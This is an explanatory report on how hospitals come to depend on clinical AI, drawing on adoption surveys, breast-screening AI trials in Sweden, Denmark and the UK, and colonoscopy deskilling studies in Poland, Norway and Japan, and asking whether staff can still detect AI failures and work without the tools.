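# Health systems' dependency on clinical AI and their capacity to detect and respond to its failures

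## What does it mean for a health system to depend on clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or language models to inform, record or direct patient care. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. Most US hospitals now use some form of it. A health system depends on clinical AI once it can no longer deliver safe care without the software, or can no longer judge whether the software is right without relying on it. Frequent use does not by itself create dependence, and a hospital can come to depend on a tool that few of its staff have ever thought about.

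### The main kinds of clinical AI

Researchers who count clinical AI tools usually divide them into predictive and generative AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) defines predictive AI as finding patterns in data to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a fall or a readmission. Generative AI produces new text, images or audio. This division works well for surveys, but sorting the tools by the job they do is more helpful for thinking about failure, because a wrong note and a wrong scan reading reach the patient by different routes.

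Image-reading tools mark what may be abnormal in a medical image. For example, a program might outline a patch on a mammogram that could be cancer, and a radiologist then looks at the same image and decides what to do.

Risk-prediction tools calculate a score from data already in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system. A typical one recalculates every inpatient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the score crosses a threshold.

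An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician should read the draft, correct it and sign it.

Language-model assistants answer questions written in ordinary language. A doctor might enter a patient's kidney function and drug list and ask whether a dose is safe, or ask for a summary of recent research on a rare condition.

Some tools act with little human input. NHS England describes a triage tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to patients' answers. It then either directs patients to a pharmacy, a GP appointment or an emergency department, or passes the information to clinicians, who set priorities. Patients directed to a service may act on the advice before any clinician has looked at their case.

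A single shift can involve all of these. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, follows a fictional nurse through a night shift. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI, including chart summaries and draft orders that she has to check for errors.

### Use, reliance and dependency

A hospital uses an AI tool if the tool runs and its output reaches staff, patients or records. Reliance is narrower. It means acting on an AI output in a particular case, rightly or wrongly. A doctor who starts antibiotics early because of a correct sepsis alert has relied on the AI, and so has a doctor who sends a patient home because of a wrongly low score. Hospitals often buy these tools because they want staff to rely on them.

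An institution depends on clinical AI when it can no longer deliver safe care, or judge the AI's performance, without the AI's help. A hospital might get through a week without its image-reading software, slowly and with a lot of overtime, and still be unable to tell on an ordinary day whether the software's readings are accurate.

A family doctor can use an ambient scribe in every consultation and still depend on it very little, as long as she reads the drafts and the clinic has not booked its whole timetable around the scribe. If the scribe fails, she types her own notes, as she did two years ago, and finishes late. She can also spot a bad draft because she was in the room. She probably loses little time when the scribe is unavailable. *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (American Hospital Association, 2026) summarises a study of five academic medical centres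 in which scribes modestly cut the time clinicians spent on documentation. Clinicians who used them saw 0.49 more patients a week, or about one extra visit a fortnight.

Scheduling software can be at the other extreme. Susan, the nurse in Wells and Park, spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI system that sets how many nurses work each shift, and which ones, but finds nobody. Her story is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so it does not document a failure at any actual hospital, but the situation is easy to imagine. Nurses see a rota and seldom think about the program behind it. If the hospital has also let go the people who used to draw up rotas by hand, then whether a ward has enough nurses tonight depends on a tool that hardly any bedside staff would name if asked which AI they use.

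Patients notice even less. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly half of US adults were unsure whether their providers had already used AI in their healthcare (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*).

### Detecting a failure, stopping the tool, carrying on

Institutional capacity keeps use from turning into dependency. It consists of the people, skills, data, authority and spare time that let an organisation detect a failure, stop the tool and carry on without it. A hospital can be good at one of these three tasks and very bad at another.

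Detecting a failure means comparing the AI's output with something else, such as what later happened to the patients or an independent reading (a human judgment made without seeing the AI's output). Either way, the hospital needs data and skilled people with time to review it.

Stopping a tool requires a working off switch and someone on duty who knows how to use it and knows they are allowed to. Susan's hospital fails here, because she can see that the rota is wrong for her but nothing changes as a result.

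To carry on without the AI, a health system needs a maintained procedure for doing so and enough staff with adequate unassisted performance, meaning how well they do the task with the AI switched off. NHS England says patients can still contact their GP practice in the traditional ways alongside the new triage tool. This is a workable fallback as long as practices keep enough people to answer the phones.

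How much of this capacity a failure tests depends on whether anyone can see the failure. In an outage, an AI system or something it needs visibly stops working. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and looks normal, but its outputs have become wrong.

The sepsis tool can illustrate both. If the server goes down, the column of scores is blank and the whole ward knows within minutes. Nobody has to detect the failure or switch the tool off, so the outage tests only whether nurses and doctors can watch for sepsis themselves. Suppose instead that the laboratory changes the units in which it reports a blood test, and nobody adjusts the model. A score still appears beside every name, but every score is too low. Until somebody notices, the hospital can't use its power to stop the tool or its plans for coping without it. Once somebody notices and switches the tool off, staff must work without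 it, as they would in any other outage. A silent failure therefore tests whether a hospital can detect the problem, stop the tool and carry on without it, while a hospital that rehearses only for outages has practised only the last of these.

Many risk tools send an alert only when a patient's score is high. If such a tool stops working without an error notice, the ward gets no alerts, just as it would if no patient had a high score. Users cannot see that the tool has stopped, so this kind of outage counts as a silent failure.

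Four processes wear this capacity down or make failures more likely:

- Drift is a change in patients, equipment, records or practice that makes a model less accurate over time.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
- Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, through lack of use; a study of colonoscopy in Poland has reported signs of it.
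- Never-skilling is the failure of a trainee to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it.

Drift can cause silent failures, and automation bias makes clinicians less likely to catch them. Detecting failures and carrying on without the AI both require people who can do the task themselves, so deskilling and never-skilling make each harder. Never-skilling seems harder to reverse, because doctors who never learned a skill need a teacher who still has it, whereas those who are out of practice can practise again.

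Doctors seem to share that worry. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that current students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% were as concerned about losing their own. The survey recorded opinions, and people sometimes misjudge their own decline.

### How widespread clinical AI is

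The standard US government figures come from a yearly survey of hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025; Data Brief 80 from the federal office for health technology policy) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Use was much more common among hospitals in multi-hospital systems (86%) than among independent hospitals (37%), and among customers of the leading EHR vendor (90%) than among other hospitals (50%). Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 79% monitored at least some of their models after installing them, but only 58% monitored most or all.

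*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to a newer round of the same survey, run from April to October 2025. It found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The 69% does not show a fall from the earlier 71%, because Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users.

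Generative AI has spread very fast in hospitals. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into the EHR in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double in a year and more than the roughly 56% that hospitals' own plans had implied. Comparing the 2024 figure with the broader 2025 figure of 77% would overstate the growth, because the 2024 figure covered only generative AI built into the EHR.

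Hospitals also reported what they use AI for. These are some of the clinical uses:

| Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from consultations (ambient scribes) | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients, such as sepsis or falls | 70% |
| Picking out high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
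| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

Hospitals that used AI for at least one of 16 listed purposes, which include billing and scheduling, used it for about nine on average. Those that got AI from their EHR developer reported roughly two and a half more uses than those that did not, after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for hospital type. Hospitals reported which tools they ran and who made them, but were not asked whether they could manage without the tools. Adoption figures therefore give only a rough upper limit on how many hospitals depend on AI.

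Scribe adoption can be checked without relying on hospitals' own answers. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used records from Epic, the largest EHR vendor, and found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on its system had adopted a scribe by June 2025. They counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent system had installed a scribe or was installing one, so some of those hospitals may have had scribes in only a few clinics, or none yet.

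The best-known figure for individual doctors comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, which put the share of US physicians using AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The full AMA report describes the 81% as "awareness or use". It consists of 72% who named at least one AI tool they use and 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offers. The 2023 questionnaire had no "uncertain" option, so 72% is the fairer number to compare with 38%. The 9% also matters because a doctor who does not know which tools are running is badly placed to notice when one goes wrong.

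Most of this use is fairly far removed from diagnosis. In the same survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The survey dates from January and February 2026, and practice has probably changed since. By November, more than half of US physicians told Doximity, an online network for doctors, that they used AI daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that this use was moving beyond administrative work towards everyday clinical support, such as searching the medical literature.

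Outside the US, the figures are lower and harder to reconcile. In Australia, Wisbey (2025) reported that scribe use among respondents to a poll by newsGP, the news service of the national college of general practitioners, rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* gives 18.7%, from a survey of 1,535 GPs. The Medical Republic suggests that both figures may be right because surveys define "use" differently. It asked GPs whether they personally used a scribe for consulting, which is a strict definition.

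The NHS in England is buying AI scribes in bulk. One regional deal covers 70,000 clinicians across 15 trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals and other services) and 1,239 GP practices, according to HSJ's *NHSE region signs AI scribe deal covering 15 trusts*. Shand and Morris (2026), who are evaluating the technology for the NHS, write in *Ambient voice technology in health care* that robust evidence on what it delivers is "surprisingly limited".

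Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 2,108 GPs across the UK, found that 28% used AI tools in their clinical work. Of all GPs surveyed, 13% used only tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So about one in seven used AI tools that their practice had not supplied. If a practice does not know about a tool, it cannot check the tool's output or switch it off.

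## Why does an AI tool become hard to switch off?

An AI tool becomes hard to switch off because the organisation using it adapts to it. Managers book more patients into the time it saves, or leave posts unfilled. A human check starts to look redundant, so someone removes it. Staff stop using the old forms and routines. The supplier builds the tool into the record system, and eventually courts and regulators may expect any competent hospital to use it. Each step can be reasonable, and the hospital can become dependent without anyone deciding that it should.

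Some of these steps are well documented, and others are mostly argued. Breast screening shows them best, because researchers have tested the AI in a large randomised trial and several programmes have handed part of their radiologists' work to it. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the usual European arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and, if either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most of this reading finds nothing, so the second reading is an obvious task to give to software. In the UK, fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show signs of cancer, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

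### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on how the software sorted it, and the software also helped them spot suspicious areas.

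The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group. The trial tested whether AI support was not much worse than double reading, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support met the 20% standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

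Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which helps to explain the gain in sensitivity. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish these from the cancers where early detection helped.

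The effect on workload was much larger. An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI reduced screen reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The full trial found the same reduction. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 109,692 readings without AI and 61,248 with it, and says consensus meetings were about equally common in the two groups.

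### Where the saved time goes

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Healio's *Q&A* (2025) that her programme was still working on introducing AI screening. By then, programmes in Stockholm and Copenhagen had been running with fewer human readings for some time.

At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, AI replaced one of the two readers in June 2023. *One AI, one radiologist* (Nicholls) reports that radiologists there had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. After the change, the queues and the out-of-hours work ended, and staff gave more attention to women with a diagnosis. Karolinska Institutet (2023), which ran the trial that led to the change, also says the radiologists' freed time went to breast cancer patients.

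Copenhagen began earlier, in November 2021, and kept more human reading. According to University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, the software picks out the roughly 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk, and one experienced radiologist reads each of those. Two radiologists still read the rest. Reading workload fell by 33.4%. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, lists cutting radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable as the project's main goal.

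Neither programme has reported job cuts, but these accounts do not give the number of radiologist posts before and after the AI was introduced. Evidence from Stockholm indicates that radiologists fill the saved time with other work, while the claim that staffing will shrink to match is a prediction. Even without job cuts, the AI becomes harder to switch off, because a radiologist who now spends Tuesday afternoons doing biopsies is no longer free to read mammograms then.

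Governments also plan to use the time AI saves. Wes Streeting, as UK Health Secretary, said that if a British trial succeeds, AI could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists "to see more patients", according to the University of Warwick's *Warwick professor to lead cutting edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer*. Screening may also expand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, predicts that workload will rise because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. Outside screening, the documented increase in patients seen is modest so far. The American clinicians with ambient scribes saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

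### How much capacity it takes to switch back

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and two radiologists read each mammogram, for a total of 200,000 readings. If an AI tool cuts that by 44%, radiologists do 112,000. If the programme then shrinks its reading staff to match and later has to withdraw the AI, it will again need 200,000 readings, about 1.79 times what its remaining staff can do.

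The Swedish trial did not test this. Nobody cut staff to match the lower workload and then took the AI away, and Jessie Gommers, the first author, has said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The calculation only shows what such a cut would mean. The same sum for the other two programmes gives a range:

| Share of readings removed | Readings left per 100,000 women | Capacity needed to switch back, if staffing had shrunk to match |
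|---|---|---|
| 33.4% (Copenhagen) | 133,200 | 1.50 times |
| 44% (Swedish trial) | 112,000 | 1.79 times |
| 50% (one of two readers, as in Stockholm) | 100,000 | 2.00 times |

A programme that gives up only half the staff time it saves is much better placed to switch back. In the 44% case, it would keep enough staff for 156,000 readings and would need 1.28 times that capacity to switch back.

The ratio could reach 1.79 even if a programme kept every radiologist and used the time saved by AI to invite more women. With AI, the programme needs 1.12 readings per woman, so staff who can do 200,000 readings could cover about 179,000 women. Without AI, those women would need about 357,000 readings, which is again 1.79 times what the staff can do.

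On the day the AI was withdrawn, the programme would have to choose between delaying results and lowering its reading standard. With capacity for 112,000 readings, it could give 56,000 women two human readings each and leave 44,000 waiting, or give all 100,000 women one human reading and use the remaining 12,000 for second readings of difficult cases. The second option would avoid a backlog, but at a lower standard than either arm of the Swedish trial.

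These ratios apply only to reading mammograms, which is a small part of a breast radiologist's work. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, where 95 radiologists fill 70.7 full-time posts. Reading every screening mammogram twice took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of their working time. Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 person-years. If Norway cut that many posts and then had to return to two human readers, it would need to double its remaining reading capacity but would need only about 5% more breast radiologist time overall. A department could probably find the extra time for a while by postponing other clinics.

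Some centres are more vulnerable than the average, though. Reading examinations took 5% of radiologists' time at one Norwegian centre and 21% at another, which had two radiologist posts and nearly 16,000 examinations a year. Restoring the second human reader there would take about a tenth of the radiologists' time, and there would be few of them to share the work.

Hovda and colleagues also show that if AI pushed the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved, because each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time and a reading takes a minute. Trials so far have found little or no rise in recalls, and in Stockholm and Copenhagen recalls fell. Still, a manager who cuts posts because AI reduces the number of readings has little margin if recalls rise.

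### Losing the human check and the old routine

The second radiologist catches cancers that the first one misses. She also continually tests the first reader's work, because the programme can see how often the two disagree and who turns out to be right. When AI takes over one of the readings, the programme can still measure how often the person and the machine disagree, but it no longer has a second radiologist's independent reading to help judge both.

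The removal of human readings is documented in both Stockholm and Copenhagen. This loss may make a failing AI harder to notice. That effect is argued rather than documented, but the design of the Copenhagen system gives the argument some support. There, the AI's score determines how many people read each mammogram. If the software wrongly rates a cancer as low risk, only one person reads a mammogram that two would once have read.

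The remaining reader does catch some of the cancers that the AI misses. Vejborg reports that among 53,438 screenings that the AI rated low risk, radiologists recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists had for comparison and the AI did not. This is a small but measured example of a person contributing something that the software could not. It is harder to say how many cancers in this group both the AI and the radiologist missed. Vejborg's slides from February 2026 still list data on interval cancers as the next step.

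The last human check on the AI may be the next to be removed. Nicholls writes that attention in Stockholm is turning to reading by AI alone. In the hospital's own trial of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246 while recalling about half as many women. These results are good enough to make the remaining radiologist look expensive. But radiologists in the trial read the same mammograms as the AI, so the investigators could see what it had missed. A programme that moved to AI alone would lose that comparison unless it deliberately kept some human reading.

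When a health system drops a check, it tends to lose the routine that supported it. Double reading needs rotas that schedule two readers, reading lists that hide the first result, and regular meetings to settle disagreements. Copenhagen still double-reads about 30% of its mammograms, so its staff practise this routine every week and could switch back by doing more of it. Where AI replaces one reader on every mammogram, as in Stockholm, nobody practises reading with two human readers in ordinary work. None of these programmes has reported going back to full double reading, so how fast the routine decays and how long it takes to restart are still open questions.

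The design of a large British trial should delay this problem. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial will randomise 660,000 women by clinic day to three arms: AI in place of the second reader, AI sorting mammograms by risk, and the current two human readers. Screening centres should therefore keep using two human readers on some days while the trial runs. Switching off the AI will become harder after the trial if the results are good and the two-reader days stop.

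### The pull of the record system

Breast screening programmes usually buy AI as a separate product, but in American hospitals much of it comes built into the electronic health record (EHR). Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their EHR developer. About half used tools from other companies, and half used tools they had built themselves, so many hospitals had more than one source.

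The market is also concentrated around one vendor, which supplied 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals in the analysis. Predictive AI was in use at 90% of that vendor's hospitals, against 50% of the others, so roughly seven in ten hospitals with predictive AI were its customers. Hospital size may explain part of this gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the vendor's product causes adoption. Large hospitals are far more likely than small ones to use predictive AI (96% against 59%), and they may also favour the leading vendor.

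AI built into a hospital's record system is convenient because it reads the patient's data directly, shows its score on a screen that nurses already have open, and needs no extra login. The same features make it hard to remove. Staff may have built alerts, task lists and handover sheets around the score, and switching it off leaves gaps in all of them. Replacing the supplier is harder still, because the hospital would have to change its record system or pay for a separate tool that fits less well. How easily it can leave also depends partly on its contract. A fault at one dominant supplier could affect many hospitals at once.

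Checking a replacement also takes work. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time to audit two models for fairness and reliability. Stanford is a wealthy academic centre, and a small hospital facing the same audit might well keep the tool it has.

Concentration is well documented, but lock-in is mostly inferred from it. Some evidence counts against a strong version of the lock-in claim, because hospitals do drop AI tools. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes health systems giving up products that patients ignored or that the EHR vendor Epic had made redundant. Hospitals can therefore switch tools off, at least when a substitute is ready or nobody was using them. The examples also suggest that some hospitals are moving from independent products to those built into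 the record system. Chang and colleagues see the opposite movement in billing, where hospitals' use of outside or in-house AI rose quickly between 2023 and 2024. They take this as a possible sign that hospitals are not tied to their EHR developer. But billing software is probably easier to replace than a deterioration score that every ward checks at handover.

### When using AI becomes the expected standard

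Lawyers generally judge a doctor's conduct against what competent colleagues would have done. If most hospitals use AI to read mammograms, a hospital that stops may have to explain why. A woman whose cancer it missed could cite the Swedish trial and argue that the hospital had gone back to a method that catches 74% of cancers when one that catches 81% was available.

This is the most speculative of the routes, and breast screening programmes are currently under the opposite pressure, to keep two human readers. European guidelines still recommend two readers, so a programme that removes one has to justify the change. According to 张, the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method. But guidelines follow evidence, and within years a few more trials like the Swedish one could mean that programmes have to justify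 keeping the second reader instead.

Such a standard would benefit patients as long as the AI worked. But if a hospital suspected a fault it could not yet prove, switching the tool off would immediately and visibly slow results, perhaps lead to missed cancers, and carry the legal risk of departing from normal practice. Almost everyone involved would feel safer leaving it on, even if the suspicion was correct.

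### The argument from shortages

Supporters of AI screening can reply that the old arrangement was already failing. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that the UK has a 29% shortfall of clinical radiologists, or almost 2,000 doctors, and that this is forecast to reach 39% by 2029. Copenhagen's programme offers screening every two years, but AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* reports that the median gap between a woman's screenings was 845 days before AI and 993 days in the first year with it. Much of that delay predated the software. For a woman in that queue, the realistic alternative to having her mammogram read by one radiologist and an AI may be waiting months longer for a reading, or getting none if her region has no breast radiologist.

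This is a good argument for using the AI. It also changes what counts as dependency. If a programme never had enough staff for safe double reading, switching the AI off returns it to a shortage that the AI did not cause.

The shortage of radiologists is a weaker argument for giving up posts or training places, because during a shortage a programme can't hire enough radiologists to return to reading without AI. AI reading may not relieve the shortage by much. In Norway, it would free about 4.5% of breast radiologists' time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the British trial but warns that it will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists.

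In other parts of health care, the shortage itself is in dispute. Vendors often sell nursing AI as a remedy for too few nurses, while Wells and Park call the American nurse shortage a myth. If they are right, a hospital that uses AI to run a ward with fewer nurses is choosing to do so. A hospital that can't recruit has fewer options and more reason to protect the staff it would need if the AI had to be switched off.

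## Do clinicians lose skills, or never gain them, when AI does the work?

A hospital that has to switch off an AI tool needs enough clinicians who can do the task well without it. The evidence that AI makes experienced clinicians worse at working without it is limited and contradictory. In one Polish study, after doctors began using AI on some patients, they found precancerous growths in fewer of the patients they examined without it. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. Trainees are a bigger worry, although the direct evidence about them is even weaker. Someone who learns a job with AI may never learn to do it without AI, and a hospital could take many years to notice.

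### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because the same doctors often work both with and without AI, and their specialty has an agreed measure of performance. An endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a flexible camera) passes the camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software marks anything on the live video that looks like a growth. The agreed measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

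*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI and compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

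The comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

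On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients. This was more than on days without AI but less than before the software arrived, though the difference from the earlier period could be chance. A manager who compared only AI days with non-AI days would conclude that the software raised detection by about three points, but might wonder whether it had helped at all after looking back to the previous autumn.

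Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in randomised trials of these tools may also have done worse without AI because they had got used to having it, in which case the trials overstated its benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. She is not convinced that deskilling explains part of that gap, because nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had ever used it.

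### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland made one such change on 1 January 2022, when it suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed up capacity, which the four centres used to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

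The patients changed too, with their median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share of women from 62% to 55%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas than women. But younger patients have fewer adenomas, so the drop in age should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustment. She also finds it unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly allocated to that group.

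The study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. This is a serious gap because doctors who hurry see less. If the longer patient lists made everyone work a little faster, detection would have fallen on all days, the AI would have offset some of the loss when it was on, and the figures would look much as they do. The study has no evidence that the doctors hurried, but it can't rule this out.

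A few doctors account for much of the fall. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could easily be due to chance. Detection also fell furthest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers have the most to lose from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest it may instead be regression to the mean: doctors who happened to have an unusually good autumn would probably have done less well that winter anyway. That could explain why the best fell furthest, but not why the group as a whole fell, since nobody had picked these 19 doctors for their good results.

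Critics also point out that the study's other outcomes did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of how AI compares with human experts, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

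This criticism is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same relative drop as in the detection rate, but the figure is noisier. Cancers and large growths are also easier to see, as Siddique notes, so a slightly less careful doctor would be least likely to miss them. The results are some reassurance for the patients, but they are little evidence of whether the doctors had changed.

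### Lost skill or changed attention

If the AI did cause the fall, it seems more likely to have changed how the doctors looked for adenomas than to have made them forget what one looks like. Three months of using it on some days is a very short time to forget that, particularly after 28 years of practice.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI helped them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

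The journal published several letters about the study. In one, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor whom the software reliably alerts may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills it would need if the AI were absent or misleading. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data cannot test it because nobody measured whether the doctors had put the spare effort to good use.

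Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They think doctors who use AI start to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They also point out that the detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions, another growth that can lead to cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree in their reply that the effect could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They say their study generates hypotheses and that researchers now need to establish whether the effect is real.

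Whether a doctor is less attentive or less skilled makes no difference to a patient who has a colonoscopy on a day without AI, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that has to give up its AI. Doctors' attention might recover within days once they know the software is gone, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. The Polish study could not distinguish between the two because the doctors were still using AI on other days.

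### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then with it completely removed. They did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The study measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The national registry uses this measure because it does not depend on laboratory results. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

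| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the three of them with the highest starting rates did 71% of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase, up from 41% in the first. Adjusting for differences between individual doctors left almost no gain (odds ratio 1.03).

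Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian and Polish results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If deskilling wears off once the AI is gone, both results could be right. This would fit the idea that attention changes and skill does not. It would also mean that a hospital where AI is only sometimes available is worse off than one that has given it up.

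The Norwegian result also calls for caution, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, which would make them poor subjects for a study of dependence. Zhou's unit at Stanford likewise tried the same product for three months, saw no benefit, and stopped using it.

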